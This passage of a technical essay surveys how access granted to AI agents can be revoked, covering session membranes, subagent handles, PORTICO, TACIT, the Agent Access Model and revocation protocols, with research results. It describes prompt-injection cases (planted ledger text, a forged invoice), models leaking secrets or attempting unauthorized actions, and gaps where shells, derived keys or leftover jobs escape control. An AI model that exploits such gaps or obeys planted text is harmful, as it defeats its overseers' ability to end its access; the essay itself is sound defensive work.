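        return toModel(object[method](...args.map(fromModel)));
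    }
    function close() { enabled = false; }
    return { isOpen, toModel, fromModel, call, close };
}
```

Suppose Alice's harness opens a session named `m` and lends it a folder, a mailer and an issue tracker, which become `m1`, `m2` and `m3`. The model then produces this tool call:

```json
{ "target": { "handle": "m1" }, "method": "search", "args": ["invoice"] }
```

1. `call` checks the switch, looks up `m1` and finds the real folder.
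2. It checks that the model may use `search` on a folder. Without such a list, the model could ask for `constructor` and start on the route by which sandboxed code reaches the host's powers.
3. The folder returns 40 file objects, and `toModel` gives each one a handle, from `m4` to `m43`.
4. The harness adds the 40 handles to the prompt, each with a short description such as the file's name.

The file names are data and cross the membrane unwrapped, so that the model can choose between the files. They give the model no access, because no tool in this session opens a file by name.

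Handles don't have to be secret. A model that guesses `m30` gets a file that the harness has already lent to the same session, and `m30` doesn't refer to that file in any other session's table. A handle that ends up in a log is therefore harmless, unlike a bearer secret such as an API key.

The table uses memory that an ordinary membrane can recover. A JavaScript engine can detect when Bob has dropped his last reference to a wrapper, but the harness can't determine whether the model will write `m17` again, so it has to keep each entry until the session ends.

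### Subagents and callbacks

Agents often start further agents, called subagents, for parts of a task. A parent agent can't lend a file by writing `m7` in the subagent's instructions, because the subagent has its own table. The harness needs a tool that takes the handles as arguments and translates them:

```js
function startSubagent(name, task, handles) {
    const child = makeSession(name, session);
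    const objects = session.fromModel(handles);
    runModel(task, child.toModel(objects), child);
    return child;    // the harness keeps this
}
```

The child session records its parent, so `isOpen` checks both switches. Closing the child session stops only the subagent, while closing the parent session stops both agents.

The name at the start of each handle keeps one session from mistaking another session's handle for its own. If every session numbered its handles from `h1`, a subagent could write in its report that `h7` is the overdue invoice, and the parent would look up `h7` in its own table and get a different file. With separate names, the subagent's handle is `a7`, and looking it up in the parent's table fails. To return a file, the subagent has to pass the file's handle to a tool so that the harness can translate it back.

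The child's table contains the real objects, which creates the same gap as the shared records in es-membrane. If a policy limits the parent to reading a file, the child gets the file without that restriction. The harness has to apply the parent's policy again or lend the child a wrapper that already includes it.

Callbacks go in the opposite direction. The model has no listener object to pass to `subscribe`, so the harness makes one:

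```js
folder.subscribe({
    added(report) {
        if (session.isOpen()) queue.push(session.toModel(report));
    }
});
```

When someone adds a file, the folder calls this listener. The listener checks the switch, replaces the report with a handle and queues the handle for the model's next prompt. Many harnesses would also start the model again if it was idle. Without the check, an event could restart an agent whose session Alice had already closed.

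### What one revocation cuts

Suppose the session continues as follows. Everything in the last column depends on the switch of session `m`.

| Event | New references | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The harness lends the folder, mailer and issue tracker | 3 | 3 |
| A search returns 40 files | 40 | 43 |
| A second search returns 15 files, 10 of them already in the table | 5 | 48 |
| Subagents `a` and `b` each get 20 of the files | 40 | 88 |
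| `a` fetches three earlier versions of each of its files | 60 | 148 |
| The harness registers a listener on the folder | 1 | 149 |
| The listener reports two new files | 2 | 151 |

`session.close()` cuts off all 151 references with one assignment. If only subagent `a` misbehaves, closing its session cuts off 80 of them and leaves the other 71 working.

Suppose there is no membrane, and each service gives the agent credentials directly. The folder, mailer and tracker each have a key, and the storage service returns a separate sharing link for each of the 47 files and 60 earlier versions. To end the session, Alice has to cancel 110 credentials and remove one subscription. She also needs a record of all of them, including those that only a subagent saw. If one request in a hundred fails, the chance that all 111 succeed the first time is about a third.

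This example is the worst case for credentials. If each service issues one key per session and checks it on every request, cancelling three keys and removing one subscription has the same effect as the switch. Cancelling a key also stops anyone using a leaked copy, which the switch cannot do. But if the subagents share those keys, Alice can't stop `a` without stopping the others.

### Does the harness have to wrap the results?

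The case for wrapping results is weaker here than it was for Miller's objects. When a caretaker returned the bare folder, Bob could use it without going through the caretaker again. A model that gets a bare path or link has only text and needs another tool call to use it. So if every tool checks the session's switch, closing the session cuts off even the results that the harness never wrapped.

Many current designs rely on this. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents. Each agent session runs in an isolated environment, and a gateway is the only way out of it. The gateway controls which tools the agent has and applies a policy to each call. One of Brooker's policies lets an agent issue refunds only below 500. The gateway doesn't turn the results of those calls into handles.

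Das's proposal puts the check in the harness and makes it narrower. Each permission covers one call and works once. It contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the call's exact arguments, so permission to send one email can't be used to send another. If the model requests a search and a payment together, the harness has to approve each separately. The proposal leaves the calls' results unchanged.

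*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compared HCP, a system that gives agents managed handles, with a gateway that checks calls against an access list. Both enforced the same eight rules over the same grants, and they made identical decisions, blocking 18 modelled violations and completing 25 workflows. HCP kept 7.7 MB of state over a thousand workflows, while the gateway kept 0.7 MB. The rules had to be enforced somewhere, but in this comparison that did not require a runtime built on handles.

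Wrapping results still has three uses. It lets Alice grant access to whatever a search finds without writing a policy about paths in advance. It lets her revoke access to only what came through one subagent or one folder. It also keeps strings that work elsewhere, such as sharing links, from reaching the model.

### Ending access before the session ends

A handle in the design above lasts as long as its session. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, argues that this is often too long, because an agent may need a file for one step but keep access to it for the rest of the task. PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's monitor for coding agents, ends access when the step ends.

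PORTICO works from a contract that someone writes before the task starts. In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. The contract gives the agent `src/api.py`, that file's test and the test command. It lets the agent request `src/serialization.py` and forbids a file of packaging notes.

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
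2. The agent requests the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues handles for it, such as `g0001:r1`, which the agent can use from its next step.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the tools it shows the model.
5. If the model repeats the old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything runs.

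PORTICO stores each handle's meaning on its own side, tied to one task, one grant, one resource and one kind of effect. It closes or renews a grant only after an event that the model can't fake, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's approval. The model's statement that it has finished a step doesn't close or renew the grant.

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a comparator that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both systems completed all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to use the closed grant, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the comparator allowed all 10. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while the comparator allowed them. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which covered file writes, changes to a code repository's history or settings,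 and network requests.

A system without revocation could hardly have behaved differently, so these numbers confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access, and Santos-Grueiro presents the follow-up cases the same way.

On a set of bounded coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while a fixed allowlist completed 180. A version that could not grant access beyond the initial files completed 21%. In a further test on real code repositories, agents completed all 42 cases without closure and 31 with it. The failures came from contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to renew it, and from models that didn't request it again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

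PORTICO also has the gap that Murray found in concurrent membranes. The tested version handles one request at a time. A version that runs calls in parallel would have to recheck the handle immediately before each effect.

Unlike a membrane, PORTICO never creates handles from results. If a search returns 40 file names, the agent receives only the names and has to request each file under a rule in the contract. This is safer than lending the agent handles to all 40 files, but whoever writes the contract has to foresee what the agent will need.

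### Hiding a tool

Harnesses usually describe each tool to the model in a part of the prompt called a schema. *RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) presents a memory system for agents that assembles each prompt from separate blocks, so a harness can remove one tool's schema before the next call to the model. In a test, the small model Qwen3-8B called the tool in 100% of attempts when the schema was present and in 0% after it was removed. Tomczak suggests that a coordinating agent could revoke a subagent's tool this way without sending the subagent a message.

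The result seems a weak basis for revocation. Tomczak argues that a model can't call a tool whose schema it has never seen, but revocation concerns tools that the agent has already used. The agent's earlier calls may still be in the prompt, and an injected instruction could spell out the call. If the harness still accepts the tool's name, the call will run. RAMPART also does nothing about the results of earlier calls.

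Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO, which hides tools from the model, with a system that kept PORTICO's checks at execution but showed the model every option throughout. In a set of 20 runs, neither system executed a forbidden action. PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts and the other system blocked 84. In a smaller test, PORTICO blocked more attempts than the other system, 48 to 39. Hiding tools may therefore save some wasted steps, but the check provided the protection in both systems.

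### Shells, sockets and secrets

A handle table controls only the access that goes through it, and coding agents usually have a shell, which bypasses it. The shell runs any command the model writes, so the model can open files by name without handles. If the shell also has network access, one command can send a file anywhere or fetch a sharing link, and a program that the command leaves running continues after `session.close()`.

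In *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published, Silverlock makes the same objection to checking only tool calls, because an agent that can open any network connection doesn't need the tools. Where it can, PORTICO works out which files and hosts a shell command would touch. Otherwise, it refuses the command or asks for approval. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees exclude any shell or network path outside the monitor. Brooker describes a more reliable remedy, in which the environment blocks all traffic except to the gateway. Alice can then give the agent a shell inside that environment, and end the session by closing the gateway and destroying the environment.

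Secrets in the model's context are harder to control. If the agent reads a settings file that contains an API key, the key becomes part of the prompt, and closing the session doesn't cancel it. Even during the session, the model can copy the key into a permitted email. Liu tested this on two existing tool servers under 132 conditions. Permission checks on each call blocked unauthorized writes, but they could not stop the agent from passing a secret as an ordinary argument to a tool it was allowed to use. Limiting what a session could do after reading a sensitive source stopped the copying but also blocked unrelated actions.

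Liu's more precise remedy was to pass content from the source to the target without showing it to the model. In Alice's session, the model could have the harness send file `m7` through mailer `m2`. This stopped leaks through handles and let unrelated work continue, but it doesn't help when the model has to read the text to do its job.

Anything the model has read can also persist in memory that the agent keeps between sessions. *ClawMMU* (2026) treats this as a separate revocation problem and labels each stored item with every source it came from.

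### Narrowing a whole task

The Agent Access Model deals with sensitive results by changing the session's permissions. This works like a membrane that can partly restrict access as well as fully allow or revoke it, although the model doesn't wrap objects.

Each task starts with limits on what it may do. The system sets them by taking a template approved for that kind of task and removing any permission that either the person who started the task or the agent service lacks. Subagents work under the same limits. The harness holds the private key that makes the task's credential usable, so the model can't leak the key.

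Silverlock's example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It may also open a support case with the processor.

1. The agent requests the processor's report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back.
2. The harness switches the task to a restricted state, which no longer allows contact with the processor or its support desk. It stops work that began under the old state, and the network closes the connections that the new state forbids.
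3. Once every component has confirmed the new state, the harness gives the report to the model. If any confirmation is missing, the model never gets it.
4. One of the ledgers contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. The network would also refuse a direct connection.

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because a task can lose permissions but never regain them. Work that needs the lost permissions has to start as a new task.

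With Swasey and colleagues' caretaker, Alice had to choose between revoking at once and waiting for running calls that Bob might prolong. The ratchet partly avoids this choice. It also waits, but the model doesn't get the protected data in the meantime, so an agent gains nothing by delaying the change.

The summary leaves the task by a route much like Liu's. A trusted component checks that the result contains only a status and totals, stores it, and returns an identifier. The model can post that identifier to the finance channel but can't attach other text to it.

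Silverlock admits that the model doesn't yet work for an agent that serves several people. If the agent summarises a document that only one colleague may read, and another then asks about it, the harness needs a record of where each part of the answer came from. Silverlock suggests labelling every retrieved item, tool result and cached answer with the authority under which the agent obtained it, and checking the labels before sending each answer. This would carry restrictions along with data, as a membrane does with references, but Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does it from end to end.

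### Agents that write code

Some agents write a short program instead of requesting one tool call at a time. The harness runs the program and returns whatever it prints. If the harness runs it in a Hardened JavaScript Compartment, with `folder` as a wrapper from Alice's membrane, the program can look like this:

```js
const files = folder.search("invoice");
const late = files.filter(f => f.read().includes("overdue"));
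print(late.length);
```

Miller's algorithm applies almost unchanged here because the program holds real references. Each file the program takes from the list is a wrapper, and the program can pass its own function to `subscribe`. The model receives one number instead of 40 handles.

Wrapping results is necessary here, though it was optional in the text loop. If `search` returned unwrapped files and the harness kept the program's variables for the model's next program, `late[0].read()` would still work after Alice closed the gate, as with the caretaker.

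Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, prevent this before the program runs. In their system, TACIT, the model writes programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which capabilities each value uses. An agent gets access to a directory only inside a block:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
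}
```

Here the block tries to return a function that would read the file later. The function's type records that it uses `fs`, and `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. A file the agent opens through `fs` also carries `fs` in its type, so it can't leave the block either. The restriction therefore applies to everything the agent gets from the directory, without run-time wrappers. An agent can give a subagent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler rejects any subagent code that uses more.

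*LACUNA (2026)* uses the same compiler check for agents whose code fills a gap in a larger program. The model can use a tool only if the surrounding code has made that tool's capability available at the gap.

With a membrane, the program may keep `late` indefinitely, and Alice decides when it stops working. Under TACIT, the program can't keep the reference after its block ends, so each new step has to request the directory again. The program's author therefore determines when access ends by choosing where the block ends. If a block runs for an hour, the compiler gives Alice no way to cut it short, so she would need a switch in TACIT's library or would have to stop the process.

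File contents need separate protection because an ordinary string can leave the block. TACIT wraps the text of designated files in a container called `Classified`. A program can transform that text only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't send it anywhere. If the program prints the container, the model sees a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues tested this container with two models, in 131 trials each, using planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. No secret reached the agent's output. When the files returned ordinary strings instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The trials measured secrecy and don't show how well the blocks limit an agent's access over time.

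Writing typed programs had little effect on the agents' performance. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover external commands that a program starts. For those, Alice depends on the list of commands she has allowed, and Odersky and colleagues also recommend a sandbox.

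### Which designs are membranes

| Design | What it checks | What happens to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Session membrane | every call, against one switch | each object becomes a handle under the same switch |
| TACIT | the whole program, before it runs | files inherit the limits of the directory they came from |
| PORTICO | every use of a handle | names give no access until the agent requests it |
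| Agent Access Model | every action, against the task's current limits | a protected result narrows the whole task first |
| AgentCore's gateway | every call, against a policy | reaches the model without a wrapper |
| Das's proposal | one call with its exact arguments | reaches the model without a wrapper |
| RAMPART | nothing at run time | reaches the model without a wrapper |

Of the published designs in the table, only TACIT extends an object's restrictions to the objects reached through it. The gateway and Das's proposal guard each call as it happens, and RAMPART only makes a call less likely. PORTICO and the Agent Access Model control what the agent may do after a result arrives, but neither attaches access to the result itself.

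None of these designs is described as a membrane, and no deployed agent system appears to use one under that name. AgentCore is a commercial service. TACIT and PORTICO are research prototypes that other agents can connect to, and Silverlock describes the Agent Access Model as a reference architecture, with parts such as the Trust Ratchet that no existing standard covers. For agents that only request tool calls, the lack of a membrane probably matters little as long as no route bypasses the gateway. It matters more for agents that write code and keep objects between steps, because a harness that checks only the first call would leak references the way a caretaker does.

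## What outlives a revoked agent session

After `session.close()`, the harness refuses every further tool call from Alice's agent. But calls that it carried out earlier may have started work on other companies' computers, and that work doesn't consult the harness again. Suppose the agent did five things before Alice closed the session, each through a permitted tool:

- It queued a job at the mail service to send 200 payment reminders overnight.
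- It set a scheduled trigger that exports the folder every Monday.
- It registered a webhook, an address that the issue tracker calls whenever an issue changes. Another agent acts on those calls.
- It exchanged its storage key for a second key, which a reporting service now holds.
- It asked the bank to reserve money for a payment, and the bank accepted.

None of these needs a tool handle any more. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call anything that can keep or pass on authority this way a carrier.

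### Three signs that an agent has stopped

Alice can ask remote services to cancel their work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and A2A, which lets agents hand tasks to one another, both have a cancellation message. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP treats cancellation as a change to the task's recorded state that takes effect eventually, and A2A guarantees only an attempt. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures among cooperating agents, quotes A2A's wording, "but success is not guaranteed", and adds that an operator has to cancel tasks one at a time. The protocols can hardly guarantee more, because the remote machine may already have taken an irreversible step. A successful reply therefore shows that the service received the request, but the reminders may still go out.

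The gap exists within one machine too. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that, in widely used agent frameworks, a tool's effect can occur after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout.

Alice can also check that the agent's process has ended, but this shows only that one process can do nothing more. The queued job, the trigger and the reservation are records in other companies' databases and don't depend on that process.

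Finally, she can revoke the agent's token through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account with a limited key. The server that issued the token then stops accepting it. But the reporting service's second key may remain valid, and another server may have cached an earlier approval of the token. The mail service may have checked the token only when the job arrived.

Short-lived credentials reduce the problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a subagent's credentials stay valid only while its parent keeps proving that it is alive. Like Miller's dead man's switch, the scheme limits how long access outlasts a lost controller, but it doesn't cancel a job that a service has already accepted.

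### Work that a provider has already let through

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested on real systems how long a provider can keep acting on permission it has withdrawn. Each trial paused a piece of work just after the system had authorized it, then withdrew the permission or cleared the queue. Once the system showed the usual sign of completion, the trial let the paused work continue.

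| System | Sign of completion | What the paused work still did | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | the permission is gone | stored its record in 30 of 30 trials | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | every server has applied the revocation | added its message in 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | no messages stored or pending | published its result in 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

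The trials forced the unlucky timing, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it matters. In the repaired versions, all the authorized work that was supposed to finish did.

The Kubernetes repair checks the permission again just before storing the record. The NATS repair waits for programs that have already received a message. In Kafka, a gate blocks new uses of the revoked permission and delays the confirmation until earlier requests have finished. The `disable` operation in Swasey and colleagues' locking caretaker also waits for running calls. Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka treated revocation as complete once every server had applied it, which the paused request showed was too early. The Kafka repair covers one kind of write in a test deployment with a fixed set of servers.

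Santos-Grueiro concludes that access has ended only when nobody can obtain new permission under the old grant and no work that already has permission can still produce an effect the application would reject. Harmless work may continue.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Alice's agent used a mail service, a tracker, a storage service and a bank. Even if each service stops old work correctly, she still has to combine their answers, and a message may be travelling between two of the services. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant for this situation.

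Revoking an agent session retires one root, an original grant from which other permissions derive, such as Alice's approval of the session. Each root has a version number, called an epoch, and each piece of work records the root and epoch that authorized it. For example, work might record Alice's approval at epoch 5.

1. **The cut.** A ledger marks epoch 5 as retired and advances the root to epoch 6. In the same transaction, it freezes a list of every service and channel that the work could reach, and a list of the messages in transit. Nothing can now obtain new permission under epoch 5, but the overnight mail job can still run.
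2. **The fences.** Each provider learns of the cut and installs a fence, after which it refuses any operation that relies on epoch 5. If the mail service accepted some reminders before its fence was in place, it has to produce a signed receipt for each. A provider only compares the order of events in its own log, so the protocol needs no shared clock.
3. **Messages in transit.** The reporting service could truthfully report an empty outgoing queue just before sending the mail service a message. The mail service could truthfully report an empty incoming queue just before accepting it. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and its recipient has to record exactly one outcome: accepted, refused at the fence, or expired. The protocol matches identifiers instead of counting messages, so a lost message and a duplicate can't cancel out.
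4. **The verdict.** A verifier combines the providers' signed reports.

| Verdict | When the verifier gives it |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | every fence is in place, and the reports account for all the old work and every message |
| Not quiescent | the reports show a live job, an unmatched message, or an operation accepted after a fence |
| Indeterminate | evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

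If a provider doesn't respond, the verdict stays indeterminate, however long Alice waits. Even a quiescent verdict doesn't undo anything that has already happened. Reminders that the service accepted before its fence may still arrive, and work under other people's grants continues.

Zhu and Wang ran a reference implementation through 17 scenarios, and all 17 produced the outcome they had specified. In the central test, a separate process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway. The effect went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with a cut but no fence. With a cut and a fence, the system refused the effect in both runs. It also refused the effect after a restart, and when a process that had opened the ledger before the cut tried to act on its old copy. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected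 44 recordings that Zhu and Wang had falsified.

The test suite contained no real providers. The services were labels, and the effects were records in a local ledger. The results are good evidence that the fence, not the cancellation, stops late effects in this design. They don't show that any existing mail service or bank could supply the evidence the protocol requires. If most can't, Alice will usually get the verdict "indeterminate".

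The proof also assumes that the frozen list is complete. If a listed service can't report its state, the verdict is indeterminate, which is safe. But if the agent used a shell to start a job on an unregistered machine, the verifier won't require a report from that machine and could declare the session quiescent while the job is still running. A membrane has the same weakness when its two sides share a global variable that its author didn't know about.

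### Access that someone else also granted

Cutting everything below Alice's grant, including every subagent, key and job, is the simplest way to clean up after a session, but it can remove too much. In Zhu and Wang's example, a shared remote worker has authority from two roots, say Alice and Dave. If Alice's shutdown deletes the worker, Dave loses a service he was entitled to use. If the worker stays and finishes Alice's jobs, her revoked authority remains in effect through Dave's grant.

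Zhu and Wang record the smallest sets of grants that would be enough for each job, and which set the job is using. If either Alice's grant or Dave's is enough, the job can switch from Alice's to Dave's in one atomic step, for the same remaining operation. The switch needs a new authorization decision and leaves a receipt. If the job needs both grants, it can't continue on Dave's alone. The tests included one scenario of each kind.

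Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for deciding which agents lose access. They treat grants as arrows in a graph and assume that any one unbroken path from a trusted starting point is enough. Revoking a grant should then remove exactly the agents that become unreachable:

```
lost(grant) = reachable(all grants) - reachable(all grants except this one)
```

Suppose Alice and Dave each authorize agent C, and C authorizes agent D. If only Alice revokes her grant, C and D keep their access through Dave's, whereas cutting everything below her grant would remove them both. If Alice and Dave revoke at the same moment, the software has to evaluate the two revocations together. Otherwise it finds each time that C still has another path, and leaves C and D active. D can also keep access that depended entirely on Alice's grant if D belongs to another organisation and the cleanup covers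 only Alice's.

In 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, an agent framework, Liu and colleagues counted 320 cases in which a shared agent still had another valid grant after one was revoked. Their rule kept the agent in every case, whereas cutting everything below the revoked grant would have disabled it. The runs repeated 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and only 13 combinations had shared agents, so the count is weak evidence of how common sharing is elsewhere.

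Separate membranes preserve the right access without a graph, because each can be revoked on its own. If Alice and Dave each lend Bob the folder through their own membrane, revoking Alice's leaves Dave's working. But a job that Bob started through Alice's membrane fails unless something moves it to Dave's, even though Dave would have allowed it.

### Why current access isn't enough to remember

To apply such a rule, the system has to know how each agent got its access. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show that a list of who has access now is not enough. In one history, a company authorizes agent 1 to export some data, and agent 1 authorizes agent 2 to do the same. In another, the company also authorizes agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both histories. When the company revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 should lose access in the first history and keep it in the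 second.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. If the company authorizes the first of N agents and each agent authorizes the next, there are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip at least one agent. Adding a shortcut changes nobody's current access but could change the result of a later revocation. For ten agents, an exact record of the authorizations needs at least 45 bits, while ten bits are enough to record who has access now.

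Choi and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of histories like these, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. Four open-weight models given short extracts of the events got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from full histories and none from extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so GPT-5.6's score of zero wasn't a failure of reasoning.

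A further test had models maintain their own record, up to 1,024 tokens long, as events arrived. This compares it with an exact list of grants supplied by the researchers:

| Model | Own record | Exact list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 pairs | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact lists fitted within the same limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. In one group of tasks, Gemma's records passed the researchers' checks in 30 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those correctly.

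Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two separate runs. In the first, a system that only advised the model carried out all eight. In the second, a system that checked each action against a trusted record blocked all eight. The model's judgement was no better in the second run, so Alice should keep the list of grants in the harness or at the provider, where ordinary code can enforce it.

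### Revoked rules in an agent's memory

Closing a session doesn't remove what the agent wrote to its long-term memory. Some memory systems also keep old facts and mark them as invalid so that people can audit the history.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems with a revoked rule, such as one letting a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question and had a model choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

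Two setups returned rules that they had marked as revoked. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 only after the researchers overrode its default filter. Both returned the old rule in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above the new one. Shen and colleagues suggest that old rules often rank higher because their wording is more absolute. The models received only the text of the two rules, without the revocation marks. Across 1,620 trials, they chose the unsafe action 43.1% of the time, and individual models ranged from 15% to 60%.

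| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| none | 43.1% |
| an instruction to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| a check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| a filter that withholds revoked records | 0% |

The filter works because it acts before the model reads anything, but it works only if the revocation has been marked. When the researchers supplied the change of rule as plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 didn't record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep didn't expose the mark to the application.

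For these cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that also looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. With mem0, it prevented every unsafe action in 810 trials without relying on marks. But with Zep, models still took the unsafe action in 315 of 810 trials, and with cognee and Graphiti the results were slightly worse than with no defence. The guard also withheld some current rules. An early version guessed which fact was older from the order of the search results. On one system, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

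A filter on one record doesn't reach summaries that the agent wrote from it. For example, an agent might read an invoice that asks for all future payments to go to a new bank account, and save a summary. Filtering the invoice would leave that summary in place. *ClawMMU* proposes a revocation counter for this problem.

1. The invoice's counter is 0. The harness stores that number with the summary, as it would for every other source of the summary.
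2. Alice discovers that the invoice is forged and revokes it. The counter goes to 1.
3. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary. The harness compares the stored 0 with the current 1 and stops trusting the summary's label. The text comes back only as untrusted content.
4. If the model tries to pay the account named in the summary, the harness traces the account number to the invoice and refuses unless Alice approves.

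Like Miller's `enabled`, one counter controls any number of copies. The harness keeps the current counters outside its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state, so restoring an old checkpoint can't make the summary valid again.

ClawMMU is a design with no implementation or measurements. Its final check covers the values in a tool call, not the model's decision to make the call. That suits the invoice case, where the attacker needs a particular account number. It would help less with the old release rule, since a misled model could approve a release without copying anything from the rule.

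### What a membrane at the provider could stop

The membranes in the previous section sat in the harness, so they could check only what passed through the harness. Suppose the mail service ran one itself, with a switch that Alice controls. It could then store wrappers in its queue:

```js
// the service checks Alice's switch only when the job arrives
if (session.isOpen()) queue.push(() => mailer.send(to, text));

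// the wrapper checks the switch when the job runs
queue.push(() => mailer2.send(to, text));
```

In the second version, closing the switch in the evening stops the overnight reminders. The same change works for the Monday export and the tracker's webhook, because each must go through a wrapper every time it fires.

| What remains | Could a membrane at the provider stop it? |
|---|---|
| Queued jobs, triggers and webhooks | yes, if they hold only wrappers |
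| A derived key | yes, if it leads to a wrapper at the same provider |
| An operation in progress | yes, until the provider's last check before the effect |
| A message to another provider | only if the other provider also has a switch that Alice can close |
| A rule in stored memory | yes, if the store checks its validity at every read |
| Text already in the model's prompt | no |
| A job on an unregistered machine | no |

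The third row depends on timing, because a membrane at the provider can have the gap that Murray found in concurrent membranes. To close that gap, the provider has to either perform the check and the effect as a single step or delay its confirmation until running work has finished.

Some checks are possible only at the provider. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an application approves a proposed change to a code repository and asks GitHub to merge it. Someone can replace the change between the approval and the merge. GitHub's own interface accepts the identifier of the approved version and refuses to merge any other, but the MCP tool in the test had no such option. In 25 paired trials, merging without the identifier let the replacement through every time, and merging with it never did. A membrane in the harness could read the version repeatedly, but someone could still replace the change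 after the last read. Santos-Grueiro also followed one such control through 20 operations and found that the tools offered to agents preserved it in only 11.

With several providers, Alice needs a switch at each one and a way to account for messages between them. Membranes supply the fences in Zhu and Wang's protocol, but not the ledger or the list of messages. A switch also can't undo an effect that has already happened. If the bank has only reserved the money, a membrane there could refuse to complete the payment. If the bank has already paid, Alice needs a refund. That is a new operation that requires its own permission, and the closed session can't request it.
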